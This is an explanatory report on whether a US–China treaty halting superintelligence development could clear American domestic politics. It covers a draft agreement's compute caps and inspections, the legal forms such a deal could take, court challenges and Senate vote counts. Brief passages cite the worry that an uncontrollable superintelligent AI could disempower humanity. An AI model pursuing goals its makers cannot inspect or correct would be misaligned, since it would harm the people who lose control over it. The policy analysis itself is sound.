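# US domestic politics and the prospects for an AI treaty with China

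## What is a halt treaty, and who in Washington could block one?

A halt treaty is a binding agreement between governments to stop the AI development that could lead to superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms humans at essentially all mental tasks. It would still allow safer uses of AI, and it would give each government a way to check that the others are complying. Nobody has built superintelligence, though several leading AI companies have said they intend to. The United States and China matter most to any such treaty because most work on frontier AI, the most capable models at a given time, takes place there.

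In September 2026 CBS News reported that, according to the White House, President Donald Trump and China's leader, Xi Jinping, had agreed to use the term "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". An American official who speaks of a super intelligence deal may therefore mean a deal about any kind of AI.

In early December 2026, the US and Chinese governments were talking but had announced no limit on AI development. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported plans for a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November. After a summit in Shenzhen, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Trump and Xi wanted humans always involved in military decisions that use AI (*Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, AsiaOne, 2026). A week later, neither side had explained how this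 would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

### Why some researchers want a binding stop

The argument for a halt begins with how developers make these systems. They use an automated training process that adjusts billions of numerical weights until the model performs well, rather than writing its behaviour line by line. Nobody can reliably tell from the weights what the model would do in a situation unlike its training. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) argue in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that a system far more capable than people, with goals its makers could neither inspect nor correct, might permanently disempower humanity and probably destroy it. They cite a 2023 survey of researchers at leading AI conferences, in which 38 per cent put the chance of an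 extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, at 10 per cent or more if AI comes to outperform humans at every task. The other 62 per cent gave lower odds, and a survey measures opinion rather than risk. Still, few people would accept a 10 per cent risk of death in other settings, such as air travel.

The case for a treaty is that if one company or country stopped alone, others would catch up. Scher and colleagues estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up about six months into an American pause. Under a pact binding only the United States and China, a developer in some third country would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. Even developers who fear the outcome therefore have a reason to carry on, because the others will.

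Some researchers share the fear but expect a short pause to be enough, because AI systems could do much of the work on alignment (making an AI's aims match those of the people it serves). Scher and colleagues reply that this plan depends on early systems being trustworthy or controllable, which is in doubt. They concede that their own plan would give up the American lead in AI, impose costs on industry and financial markets, and risk leaking secrets through inspections. They also concede that the political will for it does not exist.

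### The draft agreement of November 2025

The four authors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a California non-profit that has long warned about superintelligence. Their draft puts the United States and China at the head of a coalition that other countries may join. The two governments would form an Executive Council that acts only by consensus, and each could veto the decisions of the technical body beneath it. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a companion to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would instead create an international agency with a fifteen-seat council that could order inspections by majority vote. American senators would presumably find the arrangement with a US veto easier to defend.

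The draft's central limit is on the scale of training, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the elementary calculations that chips perform. Training a new model with more than 10^24 FLOP would be illegal. Training one with between 10^22 and 10^24 would require permission, and anything smaller would not. Further training of an existing model would be capped at 10^23 FLOP. These limits are low. Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 models that had already passed 10^24 by mid-2025, and they deliberately set the limit there to leave a margin for better algorithms.

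A limit on calculations means little unless governments know where the chips are. Every cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared and monitored facility within 120 days. The threshold is based on how long a small undeclared cluster would take to reach the treaty's limits. At a realistic rate of use, 16 H100s perform about 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second, so they would reach the lower limit of 10^22 operations in about a week and the upper limit of 10^24 in about two years.

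The draft also bans some research, because more efficient training would undermine its limits on computation. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls to about a third each year. After four years of that trend, a model that once took 10^24 FLOP would take 10^24 ÷ 81, or about 1.2 × 10^22, barely above the level where monitoring begins. Governments would therefore prohibit work on better general-purpose training methods, on training spread across unmonitored sites, and on more efficient AI chips. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, would stay legal.

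### What the United States would have to do

Training a very large AI model is legal in the United States, so the first domestic task would be to make it a crime or at least a costly offence. The draft requires each government to pass the laws needed to punish banned research. Scher and colleagues cite the Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998, which bound American firms to an international ban, and the Clean Air Act amendments that followed the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals. These precedents show that Congress can restrict private industry to keep an international promise. They are weaker evidence that it would do so here, because chemical firms could sell substitutes, while a frontier AI company would have to give up its next generation of products.

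Owners would keep their chips, but some small clusters would have to move to larger data centres, where the owners could use them remotely. If the government took chips outright, the Fifth Amendment's Takings Clause would require it to compensate the owners.

Inspectors are the more delicate matter. An American and a Chinese inspector, both physically present, would have to approve each training run in the monitored band in writing before it began. Chinese officials could interview American researchers, perhaps with an American official in the room, and China could place auditors inside high-risk firms. The United States would also have to accept up to 20 challenge inspections a year, which are visits to suspected sites at 24 hours' notice. The Council must approve each visit by consensus, so an American president could block one, and so could Chinese leaders.

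American businesses are already subject to government inspection. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps two inspectors in every commercial nuclear plant. Foreign inspectors have had less freedom. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles let Soviet and American teams weigh vehicles leaving certain missile sites but kept the teams outside the gates.

Each government would also hand over a register of the location, type, quantity and serial numbers of the chips in its covered clusters, update it every 90 days, and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. The technical body would pass everything it received to both Washington and Beijing. Chinese intelligence services would thus learn the location and size of America's covered clusters, and American services would learn the same about China's. Governments could negotiate less intrusive checks for military and intelligence data centres.

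Two further provisions would cause trouble in any congressional hearing. The first, a ban on research, conflicts with the First Amendment's protection of speech. The nearest precedent is the "born secret" doctrine, under which information about nuclear weapons is secret from the moment anyone produces it. Its constitutionality remains unsettled because the government dropped its 1979 case against *The Progressive*, a magazine that planned to publish an account of the hydrogen bomb, before the Supreme Court could rule. The second provision would let members sabotage or even bomb facilities, as a last resort, where they had credible evidence of a forbidden project, and every member would promise not to retaliate against a measured strike of this kind. Because the clause covers members as well as outsiders, read literally it would require the United States to accept in advance that China might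 lawfully destroy an American data centre.

### Bargaining at two tables

A negotiator would have to win support for such terms at home as well as abroad. Putnam (1988), in *Diplomacy and domestic politics*, called this a two-level game, in which a national leader negotiates at once with foreign counterparts and with legislators, agencies, interest groups and advisers at home. The people at home can only accept or reject a deal, because any amendment reopens the talks abroad.

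Putnam called the set of all deals that would pass at home the "win-set". Two governments can agree only where their win-sets overlap. In a made-up example, suppose the only open question is how many challenge inspections each country must admit every year. Senators who distrust China will not vote for fewer than 10, because they think cheating would go unnoticed. The Pentagon and the AI companies will fight any number above 20, because they would have to accept as many visits as China does. The American win-set runs from 10 to 20. Chinese leaders, for their own domestic reasons, can agree to 12 at most, which leaves a narrow overlap of 10 to 12.

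If the senators raise their minimum to 12, the only number both sides can accept is 12, the highest China would have accepted, so stubbornness at home has helped the American negotiator. Putnam gives a real example of this leverage: during the Panama Canal talks, the US Secretary of State repeatedly warned the Panamanians that the treaty had to satisfy 67 senators. But if the minimum rises to 15, no number is acceptable to both sides and there is no deal.

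A treaty could also fail if senators still required at least 10 inspections but the Pentagon and the companies would accept no more than 8. No number could then pass in Washington, whatever Chinese leaders offered. Putnam's diagram gives each country a single limit, but a halt treaty gives the American side both a minimum and a maximum, because inspections are reciprocal and some Americans with a say want more of them in China while others want fewer at home.

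A win-set, the range of agreements that could be ratified at home, widens mainly when people think they would lose a lot without an agreement. Putnam thought that most citizens of a self-sufficient country like the United States would lose little. A senator who considers superintelligence a fantasy sees nothing to lose by voting no, while one who believes in a 10 per cent chance of extinction should accept a treaty with many faults. The dispute over the size of the risk therefore affects how much an American president can offer.

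Putnam also distinguished cheating from what he called involuntary defection, where a leader makes a promise in good faith and cannot deliver it. In the Kennedy Round of trade talks, American negotiators agreed to abolish a customs rule, the American Selling Price, but Congress refused. Chinese officials would have to allow for a halt treaty failing in the same way.

### Who can stop a deal

| Who | What they control | How they could block or wreck a halt |
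|---|---|---|
| President | Negotiation, signature, ratification, and orders to the agencies that enforce the law | Refuse to negotiate, drop the talks, or enforce the result weakly |
| Senate | Consent to an Article II treaty, by two-thirds of the senators present | Muster 34 votes against it when all 100 senators vote |
| House of Representatives | A share, with the Senate, in every statute and spending bill | Reject the penalties for companies, or the money for inspectors |
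| Federal courts | The constitutionality and meaning of laws and orders | Strike down a research ban, or make seizures of chips ruinously expensive |
| Pentagon and intelligence agencies | Secrets, satellites, and their own data centres | Tell Congress that they could not detect cheating, or resist inspection |
| AI and chip companies | The chips, staff and records that a halt must reach | Lobby, sue, or stall inspectors |
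| Voters | The jobs of the president and of every member of Congress | Elect candidates who promise to end the agreement |

The first four hold powers under the Constitution. The others take part in what Putnam calls informal ratification, and they can stop an agreement before any vote, because a president who expects defeat may never pursue one. A president can also be ambivalent. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) describes officials holding a first AI dialogue with China while Trump publicly rejected guardrails.

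The House has no vote on treaties, but funding inspectors or creating new crimes would require a statute, which both chambers must pass. This would be true even if a president chose a legal form that avoids the two-thirds vote in the Senate.

The security agencies could block a treaty less directly, because the draft relies on national intelligence services to find hidden chips. Scher and colleagues think those services could probably locate a data centre with 10,000 H100s, are unsure about 1,000, and expect real difficulty below 100. By the same arithmetic as before, 1,000 hidden H100s would pass the forbidden 10^24 FLOP in about twelve days. One such breach might not be catastrophic, since Scher and colleagues set the limit below the level at which they expect danger. But if senators asked an intelligence chief under oath whether the agencies would catch it, the chief could not promise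 that they would.

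## Which legal forms could a US–China AI agreement take?

A US–China AI agreement could take four legal forms. An Article II treaty and a congressional-executive agreement both need votes in Congress, while a president can make a sole executive agreement or a political commitment alone. A president who wanted to avoid a Senate treaty hearing could look for a form other than an Article II treaty.

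Presidents make most international agreements as executive agreements, which do not need the two-thirds Senate vote required for a treaty. *International Law and Agreements*, a Congressional Research Service report (Mulligan 2023), cites estimates that put the share above 90 per cent. No court has ruled on which subjects require a treaty. When opponents of the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA) argued that it should have gone to the Senate as a treaty, a federal appeals court held in 2001 that the choice of form was a political question, which courts do not decide.

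In practice, how far a president can act alone depends on what Congress will tolerate. State Department rules tell officials to weigh eight factors when choosing an agreement's legal form. Most of them count against a president agreeing to a halt alone, because a halt would carry risks for the whole nation, displace state AI laws and need new legislation. The need for speed favors acting alone, as would a short duration if the halt were temporary.

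### The Article II treaty

A treaty needs the consent of two-thirds of the senators present. Once the president has ratified it, the treaty binds the United States in international law.

The Senate can consent to a treaty on conditions, so it has more options than the domestic actors in Putnam's model, who can only accept or reject a deal. The president cannot ratify the treaty without accepting those conditions. Some conditions only record how the United States interprets a clause, but a reservation changes what the United States has agreed to do, so the other side must accept it. Senators who did not want Chinese auditors inside American AI firms could write a reservation refusing them, and Chinese leaders could then reject the treaty or refuse American auditors in return.

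A treaty can also reduce the need for later Senate votes. Mulligan describes a US–Mexican commission on boundaries and water, set up by treaty, whose decisions the American government can approve case by case. A halt would need a similar arrangement, because its limits on computation would have to fall as training methods improved, and getting 67 senators to approve each adjustment would be difficult. Senators would presumably want to cap the power they were handing over.

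### The congressional-executive agreement

Congress can authorise a binding agreement by ordinary statute, either before the president negotiates it or afterwards. That takes a majority in each house, although ending debate on most bills in the Senate takes 60 votes. NAFTA passed this way in 1993 with 61 senators in favour. The same vote would have defeated it as a treaty, which needs two-thirds of the Senate.

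Lawyers disagree about whether the route suits a halt. Bruce Ackerman and David Golove have argued that a statute is a complete alternative to a treaty. John Yoo has argued that arms control needs a treaty because it lies outside Congress's constitutional powers, whereas agreements on international commerce fall within them. A halt is hard to classify under Yoo's division because it would restrict commercial companies and also limit a technology that the armed forces want.

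The best precedent is from 1972, when President Richard Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed two agreements from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I). Nixon sent the permanent one, on missile defences, to the Senate as a treaty. He sent the Interim Agreement, a five-year freeze on launchers for offensive missiles, to both houses of Congress, which approved it by joint resolution, a measure with the same force as a statute.

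The freeze left the Soviet Union with about 1,600 land-based launchers against 1,054 American ones. Henry Jackson, a Democratic senator who distrusted the Soviet government, won an amendment urging the president to seek a later treaty that would not hold the United States to lower levels than the Soviet Union. The amendment did not change the agreement, but it showed the next negotiators what Congress would accept.

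A halt could begin the same way, with a temporary freeze approved by joint resolution and a treaty later. Scher and colleagues also sketch a staged path to their agreement. Following Jackson's example, a senator might demand that any permanent treaty preserve the American lead in AI chips, and Chinese leaders would be unlikely to sign such a treaty. The parallel is imperfect because SALT I limited missiles the two governments owned, so Congress did not have to write penalties for private firms.

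### Is a limit on AI training a limit on armaments?

Nixon had a legal reason to ask Congress. A 1961 law, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *22 U.S.C. § 2573*, bars any action under any Act that would oblige the United States to limit its "Armed Forces or armaments" in "a militarily significant manner", except by treaty or with further legislation. Until Congress added the words about military significance in 1994, the law covered any limit.

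On a plain reading, a company's training run is neither part of the armed forces nor an armament, so an agreement that capped only commercial training would probably fall outside the rule. The counterargument is that the armed forces buy their most capable models from commercial developers, so a cap on civilian training would also limit the models soldiers have two years later, just as closing private shipyards would limit the navy even if no warship were under construction.

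The legal form probably depends on whether the agreement covers the Pentagon's own computers. The statute would not apply to a halt that exempted them, but China would claim the same exemption, and its army could go on training models that its companies could not. A halt worth signing would have to cover military training. Such a halt looks militarily significant by any definition, so the statute would probably apply.

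The rule has gaps. It covers action taken under an Act, so a president relying only on constitutional powers might claim that it doesn't apply, and a promise with no legal force does not "obligate" the country in the usual sense. When the Senate consented to treaties on conventional forces in Europe in 1991 and chemical weapons in 1997, it declared that it would consider militarily significant limits only as Article II treaties, which is more than the statute requires. A president who took the SALT I route would defy that declaration but would not break the law.

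### The sole executive agreement

A president can bind the United States internationally without a vote in Congress. The 1973 agreement that ended American participation in the Vietnam War was made this way. The president's authority is strongest where the Constitution gives the president exclusive power, such as recognising foreign governments, and weakest where Congress objects. Courts have held that federal statutes override these agreements on matters the Constitution assigns to Congress, such as regulating commerce.

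Under a sole executive agreement, the president can therefore order companies to do only what existing law already allows. In 2026, according to an essay in the online magazine Persuasion, the Trump administration used export controls to bar foreign nationals from two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos, and the company had to disable both. A president could promise China to use the same power again. But the order restricted who could use the models, and such an order would not obviously stop American staff from training a larger model in the United States.

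Other statutes provide weaker grounds for restricting AI models. The Defense Production Act lets the president direct industry for national defence, and President Joe Biden invoked it in his 2023 order on AI. But Mark and Scher (2025) conclude in *Governing AI R&D* that Congress wrote it to secure supplies of scarce goods, and that using it to restrict models would invite a lawsuit the government might well lose.

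Mark and Scher also point to the major questions doctrine, under which courts expect clear authorisation from Congress before an agency decides a matter of great economic or political importance. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court used it to strike down a plan to shift electricity generation away from coal. Private investment in AI passed $100 billion in 2024, so they have no doubt that the doctrine would apply to a licensing system for AI models, and it would surely apply to a ban.

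### The political commitment

A political commitment needs no vote and creates no legal duty, and a president can drop it at will. The Helsinki Accords of 1975, in which 35 countries made promises on borders and human rights, were a political commitment. So was the statement Biden and Xi made in Lima in November 2024 that humans, not AI, should decide on the use of nuclear weapons. China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026) describes that statement as brief and non-binding. The Shenzhen understanding on military AI also appears to be a political commitment.

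Such a commitment cannot compel companies to do anything, though a president can ask them to cooperate. An executive order of June 2026 set up government testing of AI models. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes the testing as voluntary and notes that no American institution clearly owns decisions about releasing models. If a president promised Xi a pause, it is unclear which office would be responsible for carrying it out.

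Some people want the talks to stay at this level or below it. R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* argues for talking without signing, because a country that honours an agreement constrains itself while one that cheats undetected gains an advantage. This objection depends on poor verification, so it has less force against a draft that relies on counting chips. Seventeen senators want to go further than talks. They urged Trump to negotiate "a formal agreement" on frontier AI, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping*, and that phrase would fit any of the binding forms.

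Congress can intervene even when a president avoids a binding agreement. The 2015 deal over Iran's nuclear programme was a political commitment, but the Iran Nuclear Agreement Review Act, passed before negotiations finished, required the president to submit any nuclear agreement with Iran to Congress, binding or not. Congress then had 30 days to review it, or 60 if the text arrived in high summer, as it did. During the review, the president could not lift the sanctions that Congress had imposed on Iran, and Congress could vote to disapprove the deal.

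This meant that the deal's opponents, rather than its supporters as usual, needed a supermajority. They needed 60 senators to bring a resolution of disapproval to a vote, and two-thirds of both houses to override the veto that would have followed. They got 58 senators, and the deal took effect without either house approving it.

A law requiring congressional review of an AI agreement would be easy to draft, but it would give Congress less leverage than the Iran Nuclear Agreement Review Act did. The Iran deal required the United States to lift sanctions, and the act let Congress withhold that relief while it reviewed the text. A halt to AI development would mostly require new restrictions at home. Congress would have similar leverage only if the president also promised to loosen export controls on chips to China, because a review act could put that loosening on hold.

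Agreements with foreign governments are harder to keep secret than they used to be. The Case-Zablocki Act of 1972 requires the Secretary of State to send Congress the text of executive agreements, and amendments in force since September 2023 extend this requirement to non-binding instruments that could significantly affect foreign policy. The Secretary must give congressional leaders and the foreign affairs committees a monthly list of these agreements and instruments, along with their texts, the legal authority the government relies on, and a description of any new law it expects to need. The State Department must publish most of the texts within 120 days, and officials must put oral agreements in writing.

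Mulligan notes a large exception for non-binding instruments that rest on the authority of the Pentagon or the intelligence agencies. An understanding about military AI might fall within it, but one about commercial AI training almost certainly would not.

### Why a halt needs a statute

Even a ratified treaty may have no legal effect on American companies until Congress passes a law to implement it. The leading case is *Medellín v. Texas* (2008). The International Court of Justice had ordered the United States to review the cases of 51 Mexican prisoners because American authorities had not told them of their treaty right to contact their consulate. President George W. Bush instructed state courts to comply, but Texas refused, and the Supreme Court sided with Texas. It held that the treaties involved created a duty between countries but were not "self-executing", meaning that they did not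 become law that American courts could enforce. Only Congress could make them enforceable, so the president's memorandum did not bind Texas.

A treaty can be self-executing, meaning it takes effect in domestic law without a statute, if its text and the Senate's terms of consent allow it. A halt would still need a statute because it depends on penalties for companies and pay for inspectors, and lower courts have held that a treaty alone cannot create a crime or spend public money. If Congress did not pass one, the United States would still be bound by the treaty and would be in breach of it.

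Congress can take a long time to pass the law that carries out a treaty. The Senate consented to the Chemical Weapons Convention in April 1997, but Congress did not pass the law applying it to private firms until October 1998. An eighteen-month delay would be long for an agreement that would require owners to move their chips within 120 days.

Judges could still interpret the statute narrowly after it passed. In *Bond v. United States* (2014), federal prosecutors had used the chemical weapons law against a woman who spread toxic chemicals on the mailbox of her husband's lover, causing a minor thumb burn. The Supreme Court held that Congress had not meant the law to cover a local crime of that kind. A halt statute would have to state plainly how small a cluster or training run it covered, or judges might exclude small cases.

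The agency in charge would then need to issue rules, which is ordinarily slow. Mark and Scher count up to 90 days for a White House review, 30 to 60 for public comment and up to 90 for a final review, or up to 240 days in total, excluding drafting. Congress can waive these steps, and the law on rule-making exempts foreign affairs from some of them, so a halt made by international agreement could take effect faster than a purely domestic one.

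Congress could also legislate first. In September 2026 two progressives, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, proposed a domestic ban on superintelligence and a new Department of Artificial Intelligence (Roll Call, *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders*, 2026). If such a ban became law, an American negotiator could offer China a commitment that was already enforceable.

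### What companies could argue in court

No treaty or statute can override the Constitution, so these challenges would be open to companies whatever form the agreement took.

A free speech challenge is the greater legal risk for the government. When Daniel Bernstein sued over export licensing of his encryption program, a federal court in California held in 1996 that its source code was protected speech. Mark and Scher infer that the First Amendment probably protects training algorithms, which people write and discuss, but probably not a model's weights, which are instructions to a machine. If they are right, a cap on the size of training runs would be fairly safe from a First Amendment challenge. Courts have often upheld limits on what software does, including limits on software for printing guns.

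A ban on AI research would face a much harder test, because stopping publication in advance is a "prior restraint", which courts presume to be unconstitutional. The government would have to show that publication would cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" harm, the standard from the 1971 case in which it failed to stop the *New York Times* from printing the Pentagon Papers. Mark and Scher doubt that courts would find that a risk nobody has yet demonstrated meets this standard.

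A licensing system has better odds in court if it has clear criteria, quick decisions and a right of appeal, and if the government must justify any refusal. The analysis also cites *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court let the government ban training in peaceful dispute resolution for terrorist groups without proof of an imminent attack. The ruling would help the government most with a concrete danger, such as AI-assisted biological weapons, and least with loss of control. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute describes the analysis as a starting point in its summary, *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (Mark, 2025).

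Property claims would more often cost the government money than stop the halt. A law that forbids a use of property but lets the owner keep it is usually not a taking that requires compensation. In 1887 the Supreme Court refused compensation to a Kansas brewer put out of business by prohibition, and in 1979 it refused compensation to traders whom Congress had forbidden to sell eagle feathers. An AI company that kept its chips but could no longer train large models on them would be in a similar position.

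Inspections could lead to claims that the government had taken private property. In *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), the Supreme Court held that California had taken property by giving union organisers a right to enter farms, though it left room for inspections that the government attaches to a licence. It is unclear whether that exception would cover Chinese inspectors in an American data centre. If the government passed companies' trade secrets to Beijing, the companies could also claim compensation, because the Court treated trade secrets as property in a 1984 case about pesticide data.

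### One halt, four routes

The example here is a halt close to the one Scher and colleagues drafted. Nobody, including the Pentagon, could use more than 10^24 FLOP to train a model. Owners would have to register their chips, executives who break the rules would face prison, and inspectors would need a budget. The example assumes that every member of Congress votes.

| Form | Votes to make the promise | Further votes to bind companies | Votes that could stop the promise |
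|---|---|---|---|
| Article II treaty | 67 senators | 218 representatives and 60 senators | 34 senators |
| Congressional-executive agreement | 218 representatives and 60 senators | None, if the same bill contains the penalties | 41 senators, or 218 representatives |
| Sole executive agreement | None | 218 representatives and 60 senators | 67 senators and 290 representatives, to override a veto |
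| Political commitment | None | 218 representatives and 60 senators | 67 senators and 290 representatives, to override a veto |

If the Senate approved a treaty, the 67 senators who voted for it would be more than enough to end a filibuster of the penalties bill, provided they all supported the bill too. The bill would also have to pass the House, which has no vote on the treaty itself. In 1796 James Madison, then a congressman, argued that the House could refuse to fund a treaty already ratified. Alexander Hamilton argued that it could not, and no court has settled the question. A careful president would wait for the bill to become law before ratifying the treaty.

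A congressional-executive agreement puts the commitments, penalties and funding in one bill. It needs seven fewer Senate votes than a treaty, a modest advantage, but it would offend senators who want to protect the Senate's treaty power.

A president acting alone could order the Pentagon and other federal agencies to stop their own large training runs, and could use export controls to hinder companies that continued theirs. But a company that trained a forbidden model would not be committing a crime. A sole executive agreement would make the promise binding under international law, but it would also cause a dispute over the 1961 statute that a political commitment would probably avoid.

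Congress could reduce the number of Senate votes needed for a halt to 51 by agreeing in advance to vote on it without amendments or a filibuster, as it has done for trade agreements. Creating that procedure would itself take 60 votes, but senators may be more willing to promise a vote than to support the halt itself. In 2015, the Iran review act passed the Senate 98 to 1, but four months later only 42 senators supported the Iran deal.

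## Could a halt treaty win 67 votes in the Senate?

The Senate that sits from January 2027 will have 44 Republicans and 56 Democrats, counting two senators who are not Democrats but sit with them. A halt treaty would therefore need 11 Republican votes even if all 56 supported it. On 4 November 2026, the day after the midterm elections, Democrats had won at least 54 seats and two races were still open (Quarshie, *Democrats won control of the Senate*, 2026). They then won Mississippi (PBS News, *Scott Colom wins Senate election in Mississippi*, 2026) and Alaska, which brought them to 56 on the Associated Press's count (Hanson, *Mary Peltola wins Alaska Senate election in final Democratic flip*, 2026).

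Each Democrat who voted no would have to be replaced by another Republican voting yes. Absences lower the threshold, because a treaty needs two-thirds of the senators present. If three Republicans stayed away, the treaty would need 65 votes out of 97, and nine Republicans would be enough. A senator who dislikes a treaty but does not want to be blamed for killing it can help it pass by missing the vote.

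Only a president can send a treaty to the Senate, so Trump would have to submit any halt treaty that reached the floor before his term ends in January 2029. Republican senators would presumably be more willing to support his treaty than a Democratic president's, and some Democrats would be less willing.

### Where senators stood in late 2026

Seventeen Democratic senators have come closest to asking for a halt. On 23 September 2026, the day before Trump was due to meet Xi in Washington, Chris Van Hollen of Maryland and 16 colleagues urged Trump to negotiate a formal agreement on how developers build, test and use frontier AI. They also asked him to consider a mutual pause in developing advanced systems (IANS, *US senators seek AI safety pact with China*, 2026). They wanted technical means of checking compliance and pointed out that the United States and the Soviet Union had verified nuclear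 agreements despite their hostility.

A halt treaty would go much further than the senators' letter, which asked Trump only to consider a pause, as a way to prevent cyberattacks, biological weapons and other misuse. In the extracts published by the Senate Commerce Committee's Democrats, the senators also said that cooperation would protect American "leadership in AI", which a halt would put at risk. Signing a letter to a president of the other party carries little political risk for a senator, yet about 30 members of the Democratic caucus did not sign. The newcomers' views are mostly unknown. Peltola, for example, campaigned on the cost of living.

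Bernie Sanders of Vermont, one of the two non-Democrats in the caucus, went further on the same day. The bill he and Greg Casar unveiled would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules. People who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies could face "the corporate death penalty", according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sanders's office. The new department would also work with the State Department towards international bans. The bill defines superintelligence by what a system can do, such as exceed human cognitive ability or plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. The draft by Scher and colleagues instead limits computation, which inspectors could check more easily before anyone had built the system.

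In *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, Cappelletti (2026) gave the bill little chance of passing in the then Republican-controlled Congress. Democratic control of the Senate improves its chances only slightly, because ending debate still takes 60 votes. According to Roll Call, Casar told reporters that some people, including some in the technology industry, object to a mandatory American pause without an international agreement. A treaty would meet that objection, so it might attract senators who would vote against the bill on its own.

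Democrats are also divided over how to deal with China. In October 2025, Senate Democrats led by Chuck Schumer and Catherine Cortez Masto told Trump that the Chinese Communist Party posed "a fundamental threat" and urged him not to trade away national security. Ben Ray Luján of New Mexico signed that letter and later signed Van Hollen's, so a senator can hold both positions. But in November 2025, Chris Coons of Delaware introduced a resolution on maintaining American "primacy in artificial intelligence", co-sponsored by Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican (Roll Call, *Senate measure would support limits on AI chip sales to China*, 2025). If Trump sold China more chips in exchange for a halt, he would probably lose the votes of Democrats like these.

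No Republican signed Van Hollen's letter, and Republicans who worry publicly about advanced AI have proposed much milder measures. John Kennedy of Louisiana wants every advanced model sold in the United States to have a "kill switch" that the companies would operate. On 16 September he asked the Senate for unanimous consent on his bill, which any one senator can refuse. Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, blocked it, according to The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI 'kill switch' bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). Paul instead proposed a bipartisan committee to study the risks of superintelligent AI, but Kennedy thought another study would only cause delay.

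Josh Hawley of Missouri and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal want the Energy Department to test advanced AI for dangers including loss of control, and they pressed congressional leaders for a vote (Solender, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, 2026). Thom Tillis of North Carolina disputed Trump's description of AI risk as a "hoax", but he is retiring. John Thune, the Senate Republican leader, was unsure whether even his own modest AI bill would gain traction (Roll Call, *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails*, 2026).

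None of these Republicans has asked for a halt. Even if Kennedy, Paul and Hawley could all be persuaded, which is optimistic, the treaty would still need eight more Republicans. Given the positions senators had taken by late 2026, it would fail.

### A century of treaty votes

Senators' positions can change once a president submits a signed treaty, so past votes on arms control treaties are a useful comparison for the current count. The 1963 Limited Test Ban Treaty banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty limited missile defences, and the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty abolished a class of American and Soviet missiles. New START limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each.

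| Treaty | Final Senate vote | President's party | Senate majority | For and against | Distance from two-thirds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Versailles | 1920 | Democratic | Republican | 49–35 | 7 short |
| Limited Test Ban | 1963 | Democratic | Democratic | 80–19 | 14 over |
| ABM | 1972 | Republican | Democratic | 88–2 | 28 over |
| INF | 1988 | Republican | Democratic | 93–5 | 27 over |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 1997 | Democratic | Republican | 74–26 | 7 over |
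| Comprehensive Test Ban | 1999 | Democratic | Republican | 48–51 | 19 short |
| New START | 2010 | Democratic | Democratic | 71–26 | 6 over |
| Disability convention | 2012 | Democratic | Democratic | 61–38 | 5 short |

Democrats will need the votes of 11 of the 44 Republicans in the new Senate, or a quarter. Under Democratic presidents, about 53 per cent of Republicans voted for the Chemical Weapons Convention, a third of those voting supported New START, 17 per cent supported the disability convention and 7 per cent supported the Comprehensive Test Ban. A halt treaty signed by a Democrat would therefore need a level of Republican support between those for the disability convention and New START. The New START figure may overstate the support available from today's Republicans, because only two of the 13 who voted for it, Susan Collins and Lisa Murkowski, were still senators in 2025. Republican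 support is far higher when a Republican is president. All but four of the Republicans who voted on Ronald Reagan's INF Treaty supported it, and his reputation as an anti-communist helped him.

A treaty's supporters can also defeat it. Henry Cabot Lodge, the Republican who chaired the Foreign Relations Committee, attached reservations to the Treaty of Versailles that limited American obligations to the League of Nations. President Woodrow Wilson told Democrats to reject the treaty with those reservations, and in March 1920, 23 of them voted no alongside 12 Republicans who opposed the League in any form. If seven of those Democrats had voted yes, the treaty would have passed with exactly two-thirds of the vote. If Republicans insisted on, say, weaker inspection of American sites, supporters of a halt might also have to choose between accepting that condition and losing the treaty.

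### Why the Senate never voted on SALT II

President Jimmy Carter and Brezhnev signed SALT II, the successor to the Nixon-era freeze, in Vienna in June 1979. It would have limited each country to the same total of missile launchers and bombers, eventually 2,250, which would have required the Soviet Union to scrap about 250. Henry Jackson had demanded equal totals in 1972, but he still opposed the treaty. One of his complaints was that it let the Soviet Union keep 308 very large missiles for which the United States had no equivalent.

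Verifying SALT II had become harder even before the treaty was signed. The United States had lost two listening posts in the Iranian revolution that it used to track Soviet missile tests, and officials disagreed about how long it would take to replace them. At the end of August 1979, Frank Church, the Democrat who chaired the Foreign Relations Committee, announced that a Soviet combat brigade was in Cuba. Church supported the treaty, but he faced a hard re-election campaign in Idaho, and he said that the Senate would not approve it while the troops stayed. Soviet troops had been in Cuba since 1962, but the dispute still delayed the treaty by several weeks.

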